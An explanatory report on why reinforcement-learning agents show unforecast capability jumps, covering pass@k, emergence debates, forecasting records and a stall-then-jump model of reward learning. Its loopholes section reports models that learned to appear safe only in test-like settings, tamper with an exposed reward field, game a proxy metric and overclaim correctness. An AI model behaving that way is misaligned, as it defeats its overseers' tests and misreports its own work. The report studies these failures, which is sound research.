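# Unanticipated capability jumps in reinforcement learning agents

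## Learning from reward and learning by imitation

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the training procedure makes actions that lead to higher scores more likely. Engineers have used RL to build programs that play board games and video games, to control robots and, increasingly since 2024, to train language models that write software and solve mathematical problems. Within a short stretch of training, some of these systems gained abilities that their designers had not forecast. The main alternative to RL is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour.

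Both methods can produce an agent. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use that word in *Agentic Large Language Models* for systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. The two methods differ in the information the agent receives during training, as a very small task can show.

### A lock with three wheels

In a simple example, an agent tries to open a combination lock with three wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. The code is 4-7-2. The agent sets the wheels from left to right and then pulls the lock. Setting one wheel is an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick each digit, given the digits already set. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for every available action, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt, made up of three digits and a pull. The reward is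 a number that scores the rollout, 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it stays shut. A policy that picks every digit with equal probability opens the lock once in a thousand rollouts on average.

RL searches for the policy with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = E[R(τ)]

Here π is the policy, τ (tau) is a rollout, R(τ) is the total reward in that rollout, and E is the average over all the rollouts the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. For the lock, J is the chance of opening it, which is π(4) × π(7 | 4) × π(2 | 4, 7), where π(7 | 4) is the probability of choosing 7 once the first wheel shows 4. J starts at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 and cannot exceed 1.

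Imitation learning has no reward in it. Somebody who knows the code opens the lock, and a recorder notes each situation s and the action a that the person took. Training then minimises

L(π) = E[−log π(a | s)]

where E is now an average over the recorded pairs. In words: make the demonstrated action as probable as possible in the situation where the demonstrator took it. The loss is zero when the policy gives every recorded action probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability nears 0. This is behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits to Pomerleau's work of 1989.

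A demonstration supplies the right action even where the agent would almost never have tried it. One recorded success gives the training procedure all three digits of the code. A reward only scores what the agent did try. A failed rollout rules out one of the thousand codes but gives no hint of which digits were right, since 4-7-3 and 9-0-0 both earn 0. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal, where you can measure how good the signal is at your present spot but not which way to go next.

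The recorded code identifies one of 1,000 possibilities, which is about 10 bits of information. The outcome of one random rollout provides about a hundredth of a bit on average. Longer tasks put RL at a greater disadvantage because, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out, an episode provides a fixed number of bits of feedback however many tokens (words or pieces of words) it contains.

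The two objectives are closely related mathematically. If p is the chance of opening the lock, the imitation loss summed over the three wheels is −log p, so imitation training raises log p while RL raises p itself. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that training aims for, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that the imitation gradient is 1/p times the average RL gradient. At p = 0.001, it is a thousand times larger.

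Imitation has drawbacks too. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network around 2009 to copy his play in the racing game SuperTuxKart. Ross drove well, so his recordings held few examples of a car near the edge of the track. When the network drifted slightly off course, it had little data to guide it, made a worse error, and soon went over the side. The same problem arises with the lock, because a person who always sets 4-7-2 leaves no record of what to do once the first wheel has slipped to 5. Ross's remedy was to let the network drive while he supplied the steering he would have used, and to retrain it on those corrections.

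Theorists are still working out how badly such errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the older analysis was too pessimistic for training with the logarithmic loss above. If the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex, the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task. But they measure the gap between the learner's expected reward and the demonstrator's, and they do not assume that the demonstrator is any good, so a learner that closes the gap completely may still perform poorly.

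When the task is a contest, RL also needs an opponent. Designers often provide one through self-play, in which the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. For example, one copy of the lock agent could choose the code and another could guess it, with the setter rewarded whenever the guess fails. As the guesser gets better at common codes, the setter gets more reward from uncommon ones, which changes what the guesser has to learn. The task gets harder without a designer's intervention. Programs for chess and Go have surpassed the best human players this way.

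### How a language-model agent is trained

A language-model agent consists of a language model and what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, a program around the model that assembles its prompts, runs the tools it calls and passes back the results. Developers train the model in stages, starting with imitation.

The largest stage is pretraining, in which the network receives existing text and predicts each next token. In terms of the lock example, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Van Duijn and colleagues give the objective as maximising the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the k tokens before it. This is the imitation formula with the sign reversed. The result is a base model, which is a language model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The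 Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

Developers of coding agents now commonly add a midtraining stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one at NVIDIA that runs for up to 500 billion tokens. About 41% of the training data is proposed code changes and the discussions around them, and 10% is records of agents at work. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It is also imitation, but it uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, which are either questions with good answers or complete records of a tool-using agent finishing a job.

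RL begins only after that. In an earlier and still common form, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The form most relevant to this report uses a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running a program's tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its method replaces the preference model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

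In each round of the training that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the policy generates a group of candidate answers to a question and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The update then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek's version scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the lock agent makes 16 attempts and 4 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from that round. This happens in 98% of rounds for the untrained lock agent.

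The order of the stages matters because RL can only strengthen successes that sometimes occur, and imitation makes them occur. A model pretrained on ordinary text would guess the code 1-2-3 far more often than one time in a thousand, because people so often choose it and write about choosing it. Similarly, the DeepSeek-AI team explain that their base model could already produce plausible solutions to mathematics problems because its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematical and code-related material, and that RL could then pick out the good solutions.

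However, more imitation is not always better. The same team trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by RL directly on the base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. They reasoned that human-written answers often leave out steps such as reflection and verification, so a model trained to copy them may explore less. Singhal and colleagues also report that, in their own training, very long fine-tuning can reduce what the model later gains from RL.

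Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Testing a series of checkpoints gives a curve of performance against training time. When researchers say that an ability appeared suddenly, they are describing such a curve.

### One attempt or many

Because a policy chooses by probability, the same model may fail a problem now and solve it on the next try. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

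pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The untrained lock agent has a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@16 of 1.6% and a pass@1000 of 63%. Its pass@1000 is below 100% because its attempts are independent, so it can repeat codes that have already failed. A person trying the codes in order would be certain to open the lock by the thousandth try.

A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. On one problem, a single attempt passed with probability 0.005, which makes the model seem unable to solve it, but at that rate at least one of 100 independent attempts would pass about 39% of the time.

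For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues make n attempts at each problem, with n at least k, and count the c successes. They then compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Using the measured success rate c/n as p in the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average.

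The main use of pass@k in this subject is to separate two kinds of improvement: training may let a model solve problems it could not solve before, or make it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Pass@1 rises in either case. If the starting model matches the trained one when k is large, and each therefore gets many attempts per problem, the training mostly improved reliability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that the two measures can even move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. If training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 climbs from 5% to 45%, while pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

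Pass@k with a small k cannot distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that solves the same problems more reliably. Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining raised pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 60.7% to 64.5%, and pass@3 from 72.2% to 75.0%. They concluded that midtraining had widened what the model can solve, but greater reliability on the same problems would also raise pass@3. Even repeated failure at a very large k does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates that a model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as high as 1 in 2,700.

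### What the designers know beforehand

People use RL largely when they cannot supply the answer themselves. Barto and Dietterich give master-level chess and the control of a national power grid as examples of tasks that few or no people can do well but whose results people can score. Similarly, the designer of the lock task can write "1 if it opens" without knowing the code. Suppose a second code, 8-8-1, opens a larger compartment and earns a reward of 5, but nobody knows about it. A policy that copied the demonstrator perfectly would never set 8-8-1, but a policy being trained on reward might find it by chance, and the updates would then make it more likely to set that code again.

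Imitation can also produce surprises, since nobody can read 14.8 trillion tokens to find out what they contain. But the designers of an imitating system at least have examples of the behaviour it will copy, while the designers of a reward-trained system have only the test it has to pass. Barto and Dietterich note that nothing in the principle of reinforcement requires gradual change, and reward-trained agents can stall for long stretches and then improve steeply. What these agents can do still sometimes surprises their designers, even though the designers chose the reward, wrote the training procedure and can test every checkpoint.

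## What counts as an unanticipated capability jump

An unanticipated capability jump, also called a capability excursion, is a gain in a system's capability well above what its designers forecast. Capability here means what a system can do when it tries, rather than what it tends to do. Scores can rise for many other reasons, and four questions help distinguish a jump from those cases: whether the system can now do something it could not do before, how far the gain lies above the previous trend, whether reinforcement learning produced it, and who expected what and whether they wrote it down beforehand.

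Suppose the lock agent opens its lock in 0.1% of attempts on Monday and in 90% on Tuesday. The gain is large, but whether the ability is new depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed, since even the untrained agent had a 63% chance of opening the lock within 1,000 tries. If an engineer also trained the agent on a recorded solution on Monday night, imitation may explain the gain. And if a designer predicted on Monday that the success rate would rise sharply within a day, the jump was not unanticipated for that designer.

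Published cases rarely isolate the cause of a jump. Between model releases, a developer has usually changed the pretraining data, the network size, the RL training and the harness, so the two models' scores alone can't show which change caused the jump. The best evidence of cause comes from comparing checkpoints from before and after RL in the same training run, tested with the same tools and number of attempts.

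### How large is the gain?

Suppose that a developer's successive releases score 20, 24, 28 and 32 on a benchmark. The steady gain of 4 points puts the forecast for the next release at 36, and the forecaster gives it a standard error of 4, which means that misses of about 4 points are ordinary. The release then scores 48. In units of forecast error, the jump is

(observed score − forecast) / standard error = (48 − 36) / 4 = 3

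so the result is three standard errors high. In time, the jump is

(observed score − last score) / usual gain per release − releases elapsed = (48 − 32) / 4 − 1 = 3

so the score arrived three releases early.

If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, a result at least this high would turn up about once in 740 forecasts. That figure depends on the standard error. The four earlier scores lie exactly on a line, so the forecaster must have based the standard error of 4 on something other than their scatter, such as how far similar forecasts missed in the past. With a standard error of 8, the same result would be 1.5 standard errors above the forecast, and a result at least that high would turn up about once in 15 forecasts.

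AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) used time to measure jumps in the history of technology. It covers 38 trends, such as bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and counts a discontinuity wherever progress arrived more than ten years ahead of its trend. In the group's example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new invention raises it to 800, which is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the invention came 95 years early.

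The choice of trend line can determine whether a result counts as a jump. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a steeper, hyperbolic curve. A new point that misses the trend line is also unsurprising if the earlier data are sparse or noisy. Of the 88 discontinuities AI Impacts found across all the trends it studied, it judged only 20 to be clear departures from an established trend, even though it had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

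A jump's lead in time is harder to interpret when it follows a stall. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count progress that arrives late and all at once as a discontinuity. If the benchmark record had stood at 32 until the fourth release after it, and that release scored 48, the lead at the earlier rate of 4 points per release would be 16/4 − 4 = 0 releases. This works less well for RL, because an agent that has scored zero at every checkpoint has an earlier rate of gain of zero, and dividing by zero leaves the lead undefined. Forecast error can still be used if someone made a forecast.

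### Sudden on which axis?

Whether a gain is sudden can depend on whether it is measured against training steps, compute or calendar time. In the benchmark example, suppose each of the first four releases used twice the compute of the one before, so the score rose by 4 points per doubling. If the fifth release used 16 times as much compute as the fourth, which is four doublings, its score of 48 fits the compute trend exactly, even though the trend across releases would not have reached 48 until three releases later.

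A capability can also appear abruptly within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size from different random starting points. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct next number stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Late in a run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000 steps in total.

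The ability appeared abruptly within a run, but at a different time in each, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. Because Pythia models learn by imitation, these results are not evidence about whether RL causes such jumps. They do show why a designer who can test every checkpoint and an outsider who sees only finished models may disagree about whether anything sudden happened.

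Disagreements can be even larger when jumps are measured in calendar time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity benchmarks, while *How good is Mythos?* estimates a lead of roughly two months, with data that are also consistent with no lead. Estimates of the trend also change. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and three months later it revised this to 4.7 months.

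### Jumps made by the measure

Some jumps come from how a benchmark counts success. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

| Chance that one step succeeds (p) | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task succeeds (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
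| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

On a task with ten independent steps that must all succeed, an agent that improves its success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.8 has made three-fifths of the possible improvement, but it completes the whole task only 11% of the time. Improving from 0.8 to 1 adds the other 89 percentage points. A small test can make this jump look even sharper. At 0.5 per step, an agent that attempts 100 such tasks has a 91% chance of completing none, in which case the graph shows zero although the true rate is about one in a thousand.

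*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also proves that a pass-or-fail score jumps when the underlying quantity crosses the pass mark, however gradually that quantity changes. The paper adds that benchmarks often create such a threshold by accepting an answer only when several fields are all correct.

The best-known argument about jumps of this kind concerned larger language models, with no RL involved. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, in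 the 13-billion-parameter version, which did sharply better. Google's LaMDA improved similarly at about 10²³ operations.

Wei and colleagues recognized that strict scoring might be part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer, and this probability rose even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They still considered the explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose among given answers.

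A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the fullest case that the measure produces the jumps, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assumed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as it gains parameters, following (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting L tokens right is that number to the power L, as with the ten-step task. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a question counts as right only once the correct option becomes the most likely one.

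"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump in ability. When GPT-3 models did multiplication and addition, exact scoring gave a sharp rise with model size on answers of four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need correcting made the rise smooth, and with more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, exact match and multiple choice accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose by taking image-reconstruction networks whose error fell smoothly with size and counting only the images with an error below a cutoff.

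Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that searching many results for jumps can turn some up by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes close to 90,000 combinations. If each combination had a one-in-740 chance of producing a three-standard-error result by luck, about 120 would do so. The team claimed that some reported examples of emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

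*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) objects that the smoother metric can fail to measure success at the task. If a model gives 4237 + 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. The paper also notes that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, showed jumps even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous metrics, including the probability given to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. One continuous metric improved earlier, but its scores were still no better than guessing.

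*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative reply by repeating the training many times. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not, although the runs differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous loss.

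They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B at random and retrained it 80 times on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of the resulting models scored near 0% on the test, and another scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or higher. The models near zero did not answer in the required format, so much of the gap between the groups reflects whether the models had learned the format rather than how well they knew the subjects.

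So strict scoring explains many of the reported jumps but not all of them, and Zhao and colleagues' result shows why an average can be a poor forecast. If half of all training runs would end at 5% and half at 85%, the average forecast is 45%, which is wrong for every run. A better forecast would give the probability of each outcome. The result also limits what we can infer from smooth averages, because pooling models whose scores jump at different model sizes would produce a smooth curve even if each jump were abrupt. Abrupt jumps in individual models are therefore compatible with a study by Sun and Wang, described by Berti and colleagues, that covered more than 5,000 models on public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

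*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter standard for emergence, requiring a reorganisation inside the network that permits a new and simpler description of how it works. A benchmark curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot establish that this has happened. An unanticipated jump does not require such a reorganisation, because it is defined by what the system can do and what its designers expected.

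### When the threshold is in the world

Sometimes the threshold is part of the task itself, as with a combination lock that stays shut unless every wheel is correct. *How good is Mythos?* quotes AISI's description of real cyberattacks as chains of dozens of steps across several machines. An attacker who fails halfway may get nothing. If an attack has 30 independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole attack from 4% to 74%. This is a real increase in danger for the network's owner, even though a score with partial credit would rise by only 9 points.

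If the agent can retry a task, the jump comes at a lower single-attempt success rate. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, will succeed at least once in about 98% of cases, so most of the danger is present well before the single-attempt rate looks alarming. Checking and repairing individual steps also makes the jump more gradual. When a person corrects the agent's mistakes as they occur, an agent that gets nine out of ten steps right is already useful, and its value grows more evenly as it improves.

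A designer who measures the per-step success rate p can roughly predict such a jump, but its timing is harder to predict because small errors in p compound over many steps. The 30-step task succeeds 4.2% of the time at p = 0.90 and 5.9% at p = 0.91, so a one-point error in p changes the predicted success rate by about 40%. Steps in real tasks are also not independent, so one persistent weakness may stop every attempt at the same step.

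### Who expected what

A forecast written down beforehand is much better evidence than what people say afterwards, when they readily say that a result surprised them or that they saw it coming. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* describes a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The actual scores fell at the far upper end of the ranges forecasters had given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Specialists in the field gave it an 8.6% chance.

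Those misses show that progress was faster than informed people expected, but not that it was abrupt, because forecasters can also underestimate a steady trend. A gain can therefore be unanticipated even if it fails the size test. In the same tournament, individual forecasters did no better across all subjects than a rule that extended the current trend.

Later forecasts came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with the results a year later. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where they forecast 88% and the best score was 80.9%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, where the best score rose from 35% to 82% and the forecast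 was 62%. Some forecasters had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on such a test, so part of the error may come from misjudging what companies would report rather than what their models could do.

All these forecasters were outsiders to the training runs, or at least forecast as private individuals, but the definition depends on what the designers expected. Designers' expectations are harder to find in print, though Wei and colleagues give one example. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later passed the test without any such change, using about eight times the training compute. The developers' diagnosis was wrong, but they gave no numerical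 forecast, so nobody can calculate how many standard errors it was off by.

### Old abilities, new habits and loopholes

A large, unforecast rise in performance may come from elicitation rather than a new ability. Elicitation brings out an ability the model already has, for example through a better prompt. Researchers disagree about how much of RL's effect on reasoning models is elicitation. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after RL can help settle a given case, provided the earlier checkpoint also gets the best available prompts and tools.

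The boundary is not always sharp. Baherwani and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from just before the leap and copied into them some attention patterns from just after it. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens each part of the network draws on. Replacing the 16 most influential patterns recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoints already had nearly everything else the task required. But the replacement patterns came from later in training, and a prompt might not have supplied them. By the ability test, the earlier checkpoints still could not do the task.

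A model's inclinations can change while its capabilities stay the same. A model that refuses every request on a hacking benchmark scores zero, but it may score 60% the next day if further training removes the refusals. The first score didn't measure its capability, because it could have scored roughly 60% all along. The change may still matter a great deal to the people it affects.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, often without the coin. Its running and jumping had not improved. People were surprised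 by the goal it was pursuing, which they could not have detected from the training levels.

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal that fitted the training levels equally well. In reward hacking, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it in a way that the designers did not intend and would reject. This can look almost exactly like a capability jump, because the score of a model that learns to alter it may suddenly go from 20% to 100%.

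*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces four "vulnerability games", training environments that each contain a loophole. The researchers trained language models in them by RL without instructing the models to exploit anything. In the game on context-dependent compliance, models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled a test. In the game with a proxy metric, they copied text to raise an automatic score. In another, the field that held the reward was exposed, and models manipulated it. In the last, models had to evaluate their own answers and too often claimed to be correct.

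The models often found the loopholes. Their scores on the ordinary task sometimes held steady or even rose as the exploit spread, so a developer who watched only those scores would have noticed nothing wrong. The exploits carried over to other settings in limited ways. Other models learned them through supervised fine-tuning on a capable model's output, and in several cases exploits learned by RL lasted longer than those learned by copying. Copying also complicates the cause test, since a model can copy a habit that RL first produced in another model.

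Using a loophole is probably not a new capability for most of these exploits. Language models can already copy a passage, overwrite a field or profess certainty when asked, so RL mainly changed which actions they took. Researchers could confirm this by telling the starting model about the loophole and asking it to use it. Discovering the loophole unaided is a stronger candidate for a new capability, but an agent can find a flaw through trial and error without any skill at finding flaws, just as the lock agent might stumble on the second code, 8-8-1. An agent with a general skill would find unfamiliar loopholes faster, and the limited transfer in the four games gives little sign of such a skill.

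Other loopholes require a skill the agent did not have before. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, some agents learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics that let them ride across the arena on top of a box. They needed many rounds of training to discover the flaw and considerable control to exploit it. An exploit like that can be both reward hacking and a new capability.

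## Why learning from reward stalls and then jumps

The hide-and-seek agents trained for many rounds before any of them rode a box. Long waits followed by quick progress are common in RL, largely because an RL agent produces its own training data. An agent that almost never succeeds rarely earns a reward, so it has little to learn from and stays bad at the task. Once it succeeds fairly often, each success makes further successes more likely, and progress speeds up. A model with only one skill shows how large this effect can be.

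### One skill, learned two ways

Suppose the combination lock has a fourth wheel, so an untrained agent opens it once in 10,000 attempts on average. To keep the mathematics short, treat entering the right code as a single skill that the agent performs with probability p. Training adjusts the log-odds of success,

ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p))

because ℓ can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. When p is one half, ℓ is 0, and when p is 0.0001, ℓ is about −9.2. A small change in ℓ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. A push of 0.1 on the log-odds therefore raises p by about 0.025 when p is one half, but by only about 0.00001 when p is 0.0001.

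Assume a learning rate of 1, and assume that every update equals its average value, so that luck plays no part. Plain policy gradient, the simplest RL method, increases the expected reward, which here is just p. The log-odds then rise at a rate equal to the slope of p with respect to ℓ:

dℓ/dt = p(1 − p), so dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Imitation of a correct demonstration increases ln p instead, and the slope of ln p is 1 − p:

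dℓ/dt = 1 − p, so dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

The two differ only by a factor of p, as the gradients for the three-wheel lock did. This factor reflects how often the agent produces a success for training to reinforce. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same two expressions, u(1 − u) for reward and 1 − u for supervised learning, where u is performance on one part of a task.

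Integrating the two equations gives the time each method needs to raise p from a starting value p₀ to one half:

reward: 1/p₀ − 2 ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − 1/(1 − p₀)

imitation: 2 − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − 1/(1 − p₀)

Starting from a success probability of p₀ = 0.0001, learning from reward takes about 10,017 units of time to reach 50%, while imitation takes about 10. But the climb from 10% to 90% takes only about 27 units when learning from reward, compared with about 13 for imitation.

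The long wait is easier to understand in terms of 1/p, the average number of attempts per success. While p is small, plain policy gradient lowers 1/p by about 1 per unit of time. This makes no visible difference when 1/p is 10,000, but going from 3 to 2 raises the success rate from 33% to 50%. Halfway through the wait, p has only doubled, to 0.0002. After 9,000 units, it is about 0.001, so a test of 100 attempts would probably show no successes. The agent improves throughout, but almost all of the visible gain comes in the last 0.5% of the time.

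Under imitation, the log-odds rise by almost 1 per unit from the start, so p multiplies by about 2.7 in each unit and reaches 10% after about 7 units. This curve also starts flat and bends upwards, but the flat part is shorter than the climb. Harder tasks delay the reward learner much more than the imitator. Adding a fifth wheel to the lock makes p₀ ten times smaller, so the reward learner waits ten times as long, while the imitator waits about 2.3 units longer.

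### Normalising the reward

Many developers of reasoning models use DeepSeek's group-based scoring of answers, known as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change the expected update, but dividing by the standard deviation does. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the log-odds now follow

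dℓ/dt = p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.0001, the square root is about 0.01, which makes the push 100 times stronger than before. The wait falls from 10,017 units to about 200.

| Training rule | Rate of change of ℓ | Wait: 0.0001 to one half | Climb: 10% to 90% | Wait ÷ climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p(1 − p) | 10,017 | 26.6 | 377 |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation | √(p(1 − p)) | 200 | 10.7 | 19 |
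| Imitation of a correct demonstration | 1 − p | 10.2 | 13.3 | 0.8 |

The last column is the fairest comparison because raising the learning rate would shorten each wait and its climb by the same proportion. By that measure, normalisation makes the jump about twenty times less abrupt, but the wait is still 19 times as long as the climb.

Normalisation also changes the quantity that training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that plain policy gradient maximises the probability of a correct answer, p, while GRPO approximately maximises arcsin(√p), which is very steep near zero. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1% increases arcsin(√p) about nine times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, whereas the two changes increase the plain policy gradient objective by almost the same amount.

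The figure of 200 units uses the true standard deviation, but in practice training estimates it from a group of attempts. With 16 attempts at the four-wheel lock, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, which is about 0.16%, or one group in 625. In all the other groups, every reward is 0, so no attempt differs from the group's average and the update is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls these silent groups. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The first term is there because a group in which every attempt succeeds also produces no update.

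When only one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it a score of √15, or about 3.9. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives the general limit for a group of G attempts as √(G − 1). So at low p, normalisation in groups of 16 can strengthen the signal by a factor of at most 3.9, not 100. Using Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the average update in the one-skill model gives a wait of about 2,600 units with groups of this size. Reducing the wait to close to 200 units would require groups large enough to contain several successes each, which at p = 0.0001 means tens of thousands of attempts per group.

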